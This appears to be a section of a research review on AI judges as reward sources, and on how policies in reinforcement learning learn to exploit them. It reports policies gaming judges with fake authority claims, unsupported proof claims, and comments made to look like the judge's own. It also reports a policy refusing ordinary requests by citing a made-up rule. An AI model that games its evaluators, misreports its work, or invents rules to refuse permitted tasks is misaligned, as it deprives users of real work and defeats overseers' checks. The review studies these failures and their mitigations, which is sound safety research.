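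Their judge was a version of Qwen3.8-27B with an extra trained output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The extra training covered general decision-making and used no reward-model data. The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the average p with

r = σ(1.036 · log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556).

This turns a raw probability of 80% into a reward of 0.71. They had fitted the two constants to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed during training. A comparison judge used the same underlying model and prompt but took its probabilities from the option letters, much as Lee and colleagues' judge did with ratings. They fitted a separate pair of constants for this judge to the same labels.

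The main measure was calibration error. To compute it, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by reward, found the gap in each band between the average reward and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. A perfectly calibrated judge would have an error of 0. The new judge's error was 0.074 and the comparison judge's was 0.141.

With the new judge, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy for the whole run, and with the comparison judge it stayed 9 to 13 points below. It would have risen above the true accuracy if the policy had learned to exploit the judge on a large scale. The researchers saw no reward hacking in the policy trained with the new judge.

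| Source of the reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge trained the policy as well as the answer key did. Its lead over the comparison judge could be due to chance, since each policy had only one training run. Calibration may also matter less for training than the error figures suggest. The update uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so a judge that underrates all of them equally does no harm. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so a better judge could add almost nothing useful.

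Calibration was worse on harder problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for correct early steps. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, and the difference could again be due to chance. The judge's calibration constants were based on a mixture of easy and hard problems, so they didn't fit a set where most answers were wrong. A change in the share of correct answers can therefore make a judge's scores less accurate even when the subject stays the same. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

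Short runs like these can reveal errors that a policy finds quickly, but they are much less informative about rare ones. A flaw that initially occurs in one answer in 100,000 has only about a 23% chance of appearing among 25,600 answers, whereas a run as long as Lee and colleagues', with over 900,000 answers, would produce about nine examples. Even if the flaw appears, 100 updates give training little time to reinforce it. A stable average could also hide an early exploit, since giving full reward to wrong answers that make up 1% of the total would raise the average by at most one point.

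The policy's small size also matters, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model may be unable to write a wrong proof that convinces a judge about sixteen times its size, while a stronger policy might manage it. Mathematics also suits a judge that can solve the problem itself. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can stay reliable through modest policy drift on checkable problems, but not that it would do so in long runs or on open-ended answers. In other experiments, policies have learned to exploit their judges. The researchers also didn't train a policy with a scalar reward model, so we can't tell from the logs whether such a model would have become unreliable in the same 100 updates.

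### Judging or copying

Anyone who can use a strong model as a judge can usually also ask it for answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (February 2024) that training a model to copy those answers often works just as well as training it on the judge's feedback. They suspected that studies of AI feedback had overstated its benefits, because the judge was usually stronger than the model that wrote the example answers for the first stage of training.

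In the common recipe, a base model learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from GPT-4's preferences. The second stage seemed to work, but it was also the first to use the stronger model. To separate the effect of preference training from the effect of switching to GPT-4, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on the same prompts in different ways. One method trained the models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. Another trained them only on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

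Training on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences improved most models over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. Training on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When the first stage also used GPT-4's answers, the preference stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

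The evaluation could have favoured either method. The same model, GPT-4 or Claude, was both judge and evaluator, which should help a policy trained on its preferences. But it may also have given higher scores to answers in its own style, which would help the policy that copied that style. Human raters would have made the result more convincing.

Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem with 100 possible answers to illustrate one possible reason why copying a teacher can work better than learning from a judge's comparisons of the student's own answers. The teacher's answers are typically around the 80th percentile in quality and the student's around the 40th. Training on 500,000 of the teacher's answers gives better results than training on 500,000 comparisons, because the student almost never produces an excellent answer for the judge to choose.

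This explanation applies most strongly to a fixed set of comparisons, which their main experiments used. With a judge in the training loop, the policy's answers improve and the judge can then choose among better ones. Guo and colleagues' results from the same month suggest that this matters, since DPO with fresh comparisons clearly beat DPO with stored ones. But they did not compare DPO with fresh comparisons to copying PaLM 2 L's answers, so they did not answer the objection.

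Copying also leaves the policy no scorer to exploit, but the policy trains on text the teacher wrote, so it gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

Judging has a clear advantage when there is no stronger model to copy. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, yet raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Guo and colleagues improved a PaLM 2 S policy with the smaller PaLM 2 XS as its judge, though a larger judge worked better. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also studies feedback from weak models. These models first learn from labelled data and then label a larger set.

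Judging can also help when the policy sometimes writes better answers than the teacher usually does, because a judge can pick out those answers, whereas copying pulls the policy towards the teacher's typical answer. In the toy problem, Sharma and colleagues expect feedback to beat copying if some of the policy's answers are above the 80th percentile. They also think AI feedback could help with goals such as safety, where developers may find it easier to describe what they want than to find a model that already does it.

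Later work has narrowed the objection but not settled it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that their method needs a judge sufficiently more capable than the policy, which is also when the policy could be copying the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of their gain may come from a strong model teaching a weak one, and they did not train a policy on the judge's own solutions. However, their policy improved just as much with the answer key, which provides only right-or-wrong verdicts and no solutions to imitate. Reliable verdicts alone were therefore enough to produce the improvement on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

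## Policies that learn to exploit the judge

Premise 4 also requires the judge to stay accurate while a policy trains against its scores. Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about this in 2023, in the LessWrong comments on Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett had written that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, and that developers would soon be able to ask a successor, "GPT-N", whether an outcome was good and use its reply as an adequate "human value function". Kokotajlo restated this as a plan to train a more autonomous system with GPT-N's verdicts as the reward. Barnett agreed, with caveats, that this was basically his proposal, and put the chance that the general strategy would work above 50%.

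Kokotajlo objected that GPT-N might give high scores to some harmful or dishonest texts. If training had taught a system to produce whatever GPT-N would normally rate highly, and the system then read a paper containing such a text, it would produce that text, even if it had been deployed and its training had ended. Barnett had already granted that "weird bugs" might appear if training pushed a human-level specification of values to extremes, but he raised this as a problem for superintelligent systems.

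### A trick that also worked on the gold standard

An 8-billion-parameter policy has since found such texts through training alone. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a design like that of Gao and colleagues, with a large model in place of human judgement. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9.

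The researchers trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 answers that the gold standard had scored. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. The others, the reasoning judges, first learned to reproduce the gold standard's written reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them more the closer their scores came to the gold standard's.

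Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b periodically scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With judges that did not reason, the result resembled that of Gao and colleagues. The training judge's score climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the gold standard's score rose and then fell. Every policy ended in severe reward hacking. With larger judges, the gold standard's score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The researchers also tried four KL penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, with that judge and the Llama-3.1-8B policy, but none stopped the hacking.

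With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold standard's score also kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. But the score was misleading, because the Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing a rule it had made up, and to add text presenting the refusal as correct. It did this consistently across the hundred or so answers the researchers inspected, and the gold standard rewarded it. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers crafted to win a high score. Several rewritten versions of the instructions, some aimed at this trick, did not help.

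The trick also worked on a different judge and task. In the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's much stronger o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, partly by misrepresenting what the user had asked for. The policies that started from Qwen models did not score as high on this benchmark.

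Static accuracy did not predict any of this. The table shows each fitted judge's agreement with the gold standard (Krippendorff's α) and the trained policies' gold-standard scores late in the run.

| Training judge | Agreement (α) | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold standard | 0.90 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 0.86 | Low |
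| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 0.89 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one of the two with the lowest led to high gold scores. The outcome depended on whether the judge had learned to reason the way the gold standard does. A likely explanation is that a judge that reaches similar scores through different reasoning has flaws of its own, which the policy exploits. The gold standard does not share those flaws, so it gives the answers lower scores. A judge that copies the gold standard's reasoning probably copies its flaws too, so an answer that gets an undeservedly high score from one will often get one from the other.

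If so, the reasoning judges led the policy to exploit a flaw in the gold model that was measuring quality. Researchers who rely on a gold model can mistake such exploitation for improvement unless they also read the answers.

The policies in this experiment trained against models fitted to imitate gpt-oss-120b, never against gpt-oss-120b itself. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to deceive a strong judge, but not how soon or how often this would happen if the policy trained directly on that judge. Both deceived models date from 2025, and newer judges might recognise the trick. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on one unfitted judge, the original Qwen3-4B, which they prompted to reason. It soon gave the policies higher scores, but their gold-standard scores improved little. This is discouraging for direct AI feedback from a small judge, but is only weak evidence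 about a large one.

### Training directly on a prompted judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with a prompted, unfitted judge as the only source of reward. Each question had its own weighted rubric, and the judge decided which criteria the answer met. In each field, they trained one policy with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with gpt-oss-120b.

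A panel of three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results without affecting the training. Every 25 updates, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three models rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
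|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, increasingly learned to write answers that only that judge scored as meeting the criteria. Its performance also fell on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving on HealthBench at the end of training.

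Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But the steady 15–21% may not be learned exploitation. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrongly credited 4.8% of all the medical criteria and wrongly rejected 3.2%. In the researchers' sample, the starting policy met about 30% of the criteria by weight. At those rates, the judge would credit about 31.6% of the criteria, and about 15% of its credits would be wrong before any training. Criteria whose verdict has just changed are probably borderline cases, where errors are even more common. The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting its judge is a rising share of wrong credits, and that share rose only with the weaker judge.

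These runs are the best evidence here for the second half of premise 4, though each combination of judge and field was run only once. A strong prompted judge kept roughly its original accuracy on the criteria, while a weak one did not. The strong judge made only about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Typically, it credited a criterion that the answer had only partly met, or treated something the answer implied as stated.

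Even with accurate marking, the policies got worse in some ways. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the starting policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

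The rubrics are the likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding faults such as errors. A policy can therefore earn most of the credit by adding material, and the longer answers also contained more false claims. The policy exploited the rubrics, which the judge applied more or less correctly. A developer who uses a judge's scores as the reward therefore needs both a good rubric and a judge that applies it correctly. The researchers did not train a policy using the same judge without a rubric, so it is unknown whether that would have worked better.

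### Which flaws a policy finds

A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never exploits. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based judges of mathematical answers beat rule-based checkers on fixed tests, but are more vulnerable to reward hacking in training. One small general model often accepted worthless answers when the researchers tested it as a judge, yet no policy exploited it during training. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model into a more accurate judge, a policy did exploit it.

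Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases with a simple product. Training can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge then rewards it. For a policy that writes N answers per step,

exposure = N · p · FPR,

where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

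In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 answers per step, and an ordinary Qwen mathematics model was prompted to judge each one by comparing it with the correct answer. Two patterns mattered, neither of which contained any mathematics. In the first, the policy appealed to some authority to claim that its answer was correct, and in the second, it claimed that its answer was correct and provable but gave no solution.

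| | Claim of authority | Claim of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Expected number per step | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60, because it was already producing that pattern more than three times as often as the claim of proof. The claim of proof would have looked more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

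Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges, some of them ordinary models and others fitted for checking answers. They tracked 14 known patterns of answers without a real solution, and counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The first pattern exploited had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs, and the highest starting frequency in only 2.

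If we pick one exploited pattern and one unexploited pattern at random from the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 94% of the time. The judge's overall static accuracy does so only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the policy tended to exploit some of the more accurate judges.

This explains why the judge with higher static accuracy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* was exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the fitted judge and the original model. The fitted judge had a static accuracy of 97.9%, against 93.3% for the original, but it accepted two of the common patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fitted judge in all three runs and the original in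 one.

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation starts. In the main runs, the step at which exploitation began was about 280 divided by the exposure, after the winning pattern had earned a few hundred rewards. For the example's exposure of 3.3, the fit gave step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153.

It does not predict what happens afterwards. In a second run with the same two patterns, the claim of authority again came first, at step 50, but the claim of proof began to spread at step 70 and later replaced it. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of the answers, so both patterns tended to beat their GRPO group's average and could spread. Once most answers in a group used the claim of authority, the group's average was near that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepted more often could still spread.

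In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation started only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

### Seeded flaws and hard problems

These results come from an artificial setting. The untrained policy produced the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns into the examples they used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning. In the main runs, about a quarter of those examples were seeded. In six later runs, including the worked example, two patterns made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again correctly predicted the first exploit every time.

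Without seeding, the policy did not exploit even the most vulnerable judge within 300 steps. For an exposure of 0.03, the timing formula predicts that exploitation would start after step 10,000, but this is a large extrapolation because the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred in the main runs was 1.92. Seeding can also happen by accident. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1% of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data was enough for the behaviour to return in reinforcement learning.

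Difficulty mattered as much as seeding. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time, compared with 76% for easy ones. The judges accepted the worthless patterns equally often in both cases, but an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are accepted. Exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

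This finding is awkward for developers, who have most to gain from training on problems that the policy seldom solves. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge also overrated answers on hard problems, though they saw no sign of hacking. Their judge was a version of Qwen3.8-27B. Lyu and colleagues tested the ordinary version of that model, and it accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. The slightly older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of the patterns, a single punctuation mark, on 85% of problems. Recent judges can evidently differ greatly in how often they accept such patterns, and one cannot tell from their size which are safe.

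Liu and colleagues' policies developed their trick without any seeding, but this does not necessarily conflict with these results. Their runs were up to four times as long, and their judges gave graded scores for open-ended requests instead of comparing a short answer with a key. With graded scores, a crude version of a trick can earn slightly more than an honest answer, and the next version slightly more again, so the policy can gradually develop a trick that the starting policy would almost never have written. An exposure calculated before training would miss this trick because the complete pattern is not yet there to count.

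### The same judge, different discoveries

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how policies discover a judge's flaws in open-ended tasks by deliberately adding a flaw. One prompted Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each answer normally. A second copy checked for a chosen feature, which could be certain words, a blessing, a particular format or praise of the answer itself. If the feature was present, the training code added 0.5 to the reward. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when a 4-billion-parameter policy began to optimise for the bonus instead of quality.

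The bonus stayed the same size throughout training. The policy started exploiting it after between 68 and 478 steps in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, and never did in the other two. On instruction-following tasks, it started exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116, for format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478.

The order seems to depend on whether a feature is more common in good answers or bad ones. Early on, the rewarded words appeared slightly more often in good answers, so training that favoured good answers spread the words too. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training at first discouraged it. Habits that usually accompany good work may therefore be the most dangerous for a judge to overrate and the hardest to notice.

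The flaw did harm even though it was discovered slowly. The starting policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training raised the score to 47.4 with the unmodified judge but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. The bonus was large and artificial, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about real judges.

### A stale scorer and an exploitable one

The argument for direct AI feedback is that a reward model goes stale and a judge does not. Neither changes during a run unless somebody retrains it. A reward model is stale when its errors lie mainly on answers unlike the comparisons it was trained on, so it scores the starting policy's answers accurately but a later policy's answers badly. A scorer is exploitable when it overrates some kind of answer that the policy can learn to produce. Staleness often makes a reward model exploitable, but a judge can be exploitable without having been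 fitted to a set of comparisons.

The flaws in these experiments existed before training began, and only the policy changed during training. Lyu and colleagues measured each false-positive rate in advance, and Wang and colleagues wrote the flaw into the reward themselves. Training makes an overrated answer more common in the same way whether the error comes from a gap in a dataset or a weakness in a general model.

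A judge that does not go stale therefore avoids only one source of error. Whether it is the safer scorer depends on how many flaws it has that the policy can find, which varies from judge to judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs suggest that a strong judge can have few enough of these flaws for training to work, at least for several hundred steps and when the judge only has to check written criteria. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a longer run can uncover a flaw that nobody had listed.

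Developers can look for the known flaws in a relatively small sample of answers. Lyu and colleagues found every pattern that could win in 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of what one run produces. Developers should repeat the check on later versions of the policy, because its habits change and a second exploit can replace the first.

For unknown flaws, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no second judge. They add the rubric to the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted, the two sets of probabilities converge. In every run, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The test would not reveal a bad rubric, since a policy can learn to follow a bad rubric as thoroughly as a good one.

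Reading the answers is still the simplest check, and it is how Liu and colleagues discovered that their best-scoring policy was refusing to do the task. A random sample of 100 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any trick that appears in 3% of answers. The reader still has to recognise the trick, which is easy for an absurd refusal and much harder for a plausible proof with a false step.

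## Does it help that the judge is stronger than the policy?

Proposals for direct AI feedback usually assume that the judge is stronger than the policy. "Stronger" could mean that the judge has more parameters, is better at the task, or is better at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Only the last affects the reward directly. Size and skill at the task help if they make the judge's verdicts more accurate, which they don't always do.

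### Solving problems and marking answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then marked answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solutions. Overall, the models that were better at solving problems were also better at marking answers. But on hard mathematics problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, marking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

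One reason is that judges often rely on their own solutions, which may be wrong. When a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39% of the time.

The share of errors a judge caught also depended on which model made them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer model less than half the judge's size. Weaker models tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while stronger models often carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

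This can weaken training even if the policy never learns to trick the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers. A right answer then gets 0.63 more reward on average than a wrong one if the wrong answers are like Llama's, but only 0.12 more if they are like Qwen3's. A policy's wrong answers may change in a similar way as it improves during training, so a judge that is much stronger than the policy at the start can become much less useful by the end.

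Lyu and colleagues also found that a judge can be fooled even when it has the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy used unnecessary brackets and HTML tags to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the answers to its school mathematics problems. Adding a penalty on large gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, prevented most of this. With the penalty, a weaker judge gave the same result as a stronger judge without it, so changes to the training method can sometimes make up for a weaker judge.

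### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared two explanations of how quickly and how far a policy learns to fool its judge. One is that this depends on how much stronger the judge is than the policy, so a much stronger judge should take longer to fool. The other is that it depends on the judge's own accuracy, whichever policy it is scoring.

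Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. These were matched with eight frozen judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to form 12 policy–judge pairs. Wang gave each judge a problem and an answer, but not the correct solution, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probabilities the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No".

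Before training, Wang measured how well each judge told right answers from wrong ones by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The table shows the seven judges that trained the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
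|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded this, but average held-out accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any pair. Most of the new acceptances were therefore mistakes. The policies did not use strange symbols or other obvious tricks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one answer in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning, and a judge that worked through the sum might have caught the error.

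Across the 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would mean an exactly reversed order). Size predicted this less well. Within each family the larger judge was fooled less, but the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers. Two of those three were about sixteen times the size of the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same ratio in their experiment and saw no reward hacking.

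Wang had also planned a direct test of whether a judge's larger lead over the policy slows the policy down. The test paired the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger lead, both in relative size and in a measure that compares the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy. Yet the policy paired with it took only about 26 steps to move the judge halfway from its initial error rate to accepting every wrong answer, while the other policy took about 90 steps, or 3.5 times as long.

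The exact ratio is uncertain because the 7-billion-parameter judge levelled off close to the halfway mark, and one of its four runs did not reach it within 150 steps. With a lower threshold, the ratio was 2.6. A second planned comparison was also evidence against the idea that a larger lead gives more protection.

Wang cautions that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The judge's lead is measured as its AUC on a logarithmic scale minus a constant for each policy. With only two policies, the lead and the AUC are closely related by construction. Wang also recorded problem-solving ability for only two of the judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether skill at the task protects a judge.

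A control run with the correct answers as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. The training method could therefore improve that policy, and the judges' errors kept its accuracy flat when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points in the control run, which could be chance, so the judges' errors may not explain why it didn't improve with their rewards.

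These accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always writes the most probable next token, so they leave out a benefit that appears when answers are sampled at random, as chatbots normally do. With random sampling, 50 training steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised the larger policy's held-out accuracy by 23 percentage points. The policy gave the answers that were already most likely more consistently, but did not get noticeably better at finding correct ones. Training on the correct answers had the same early effect.

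### Larger judges and more accurate ones

Most developers don't need a judge for school mathematics, because they can check those answers with a program. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where no such check exists. They fitted a 32-billion-parameter model to votes on Reddit stories and used it as the gold standard. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then fitted judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to the gold standard's preferences.

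Half of these judges chose the better of two stories immediately, while the rest had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason first. The researchers trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with Guo and colleagues' method, in which a judge compares two newly generated answers at each DPO step. The gold standard then rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons.

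Judges larger than the policy still helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, immediate judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. Among the reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. The highest rating, 1645, went to an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Guo and colleagues also found that a judge can be useful even when it is smaller than the policy.

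The reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the immediate judges on the fixed test at every size. But policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their peak was 126 points higher on average across all eight. The most accurate version of a reasoning judge wasn't the best for training either. A version that scored 79.2% on the fixed test trained a better policy than a later version that scored 82.3%.

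These results do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The gold standard also chose without reasoning first, so it may share quirks with the immediate judges. Liu and colleagues used a gold standard that reasoned and found the opposite pattern, with reasoning judges leading to higher gold scores. In both experiments, the policies with the highest gold scores came from the judges that worked most like the gold standard.

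Two other results suggest that the gold ratings overstate quality. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with an immediate judge began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger model compare stories from two of the matched settings, it preferred those from the policies trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases. No people rated the stories. The seven-of-eight result is therefore good evidence that static accuracy can mislead, but weak evidence about which kind of judge trains a better writer.

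Fixed tests can also miss differences between judges. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that judges with similar accuracy before training differed during it, and the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. To protect training, a judge therefore needs more than a high AUC on the starting policy's answers. It also has to keep telling right from wrong as the answers change. General capability seems to help with that, although Lyu and colleagues saw policies exploit the more accurate of two judges more often.

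The policy's strength may also matter. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest were still near their best at the end of the run. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, which would support the idea that the judge's advantage over the policy matters. But the pattern did not appear with the immediate judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another, which is another reason to test each pairing.

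### When the policy overtakes the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, deliberately used a judge weaker than the policy. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

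With plain AI feedback, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less accurate. The policy had learned to insert comments into its answers that were made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

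To counter this, the researchers trained the policy to play two roles in a debate. As the solver, it writes a solution, and as the critic, it argues against that solution. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes that accept the answer, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

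The critic therefore has an incentive to expose any trick the solver discovers. The judge still has to decide who is right, but it can check an error the critic has pointed out instead of finding it alone. The critic can improve as the policy gets better at mathematics, while an unaided judge stays the same.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Plain AI feedback | 72.6% |
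| AI feedback with debate | 74.7% |
| Reward from the true answers | 77.3% |

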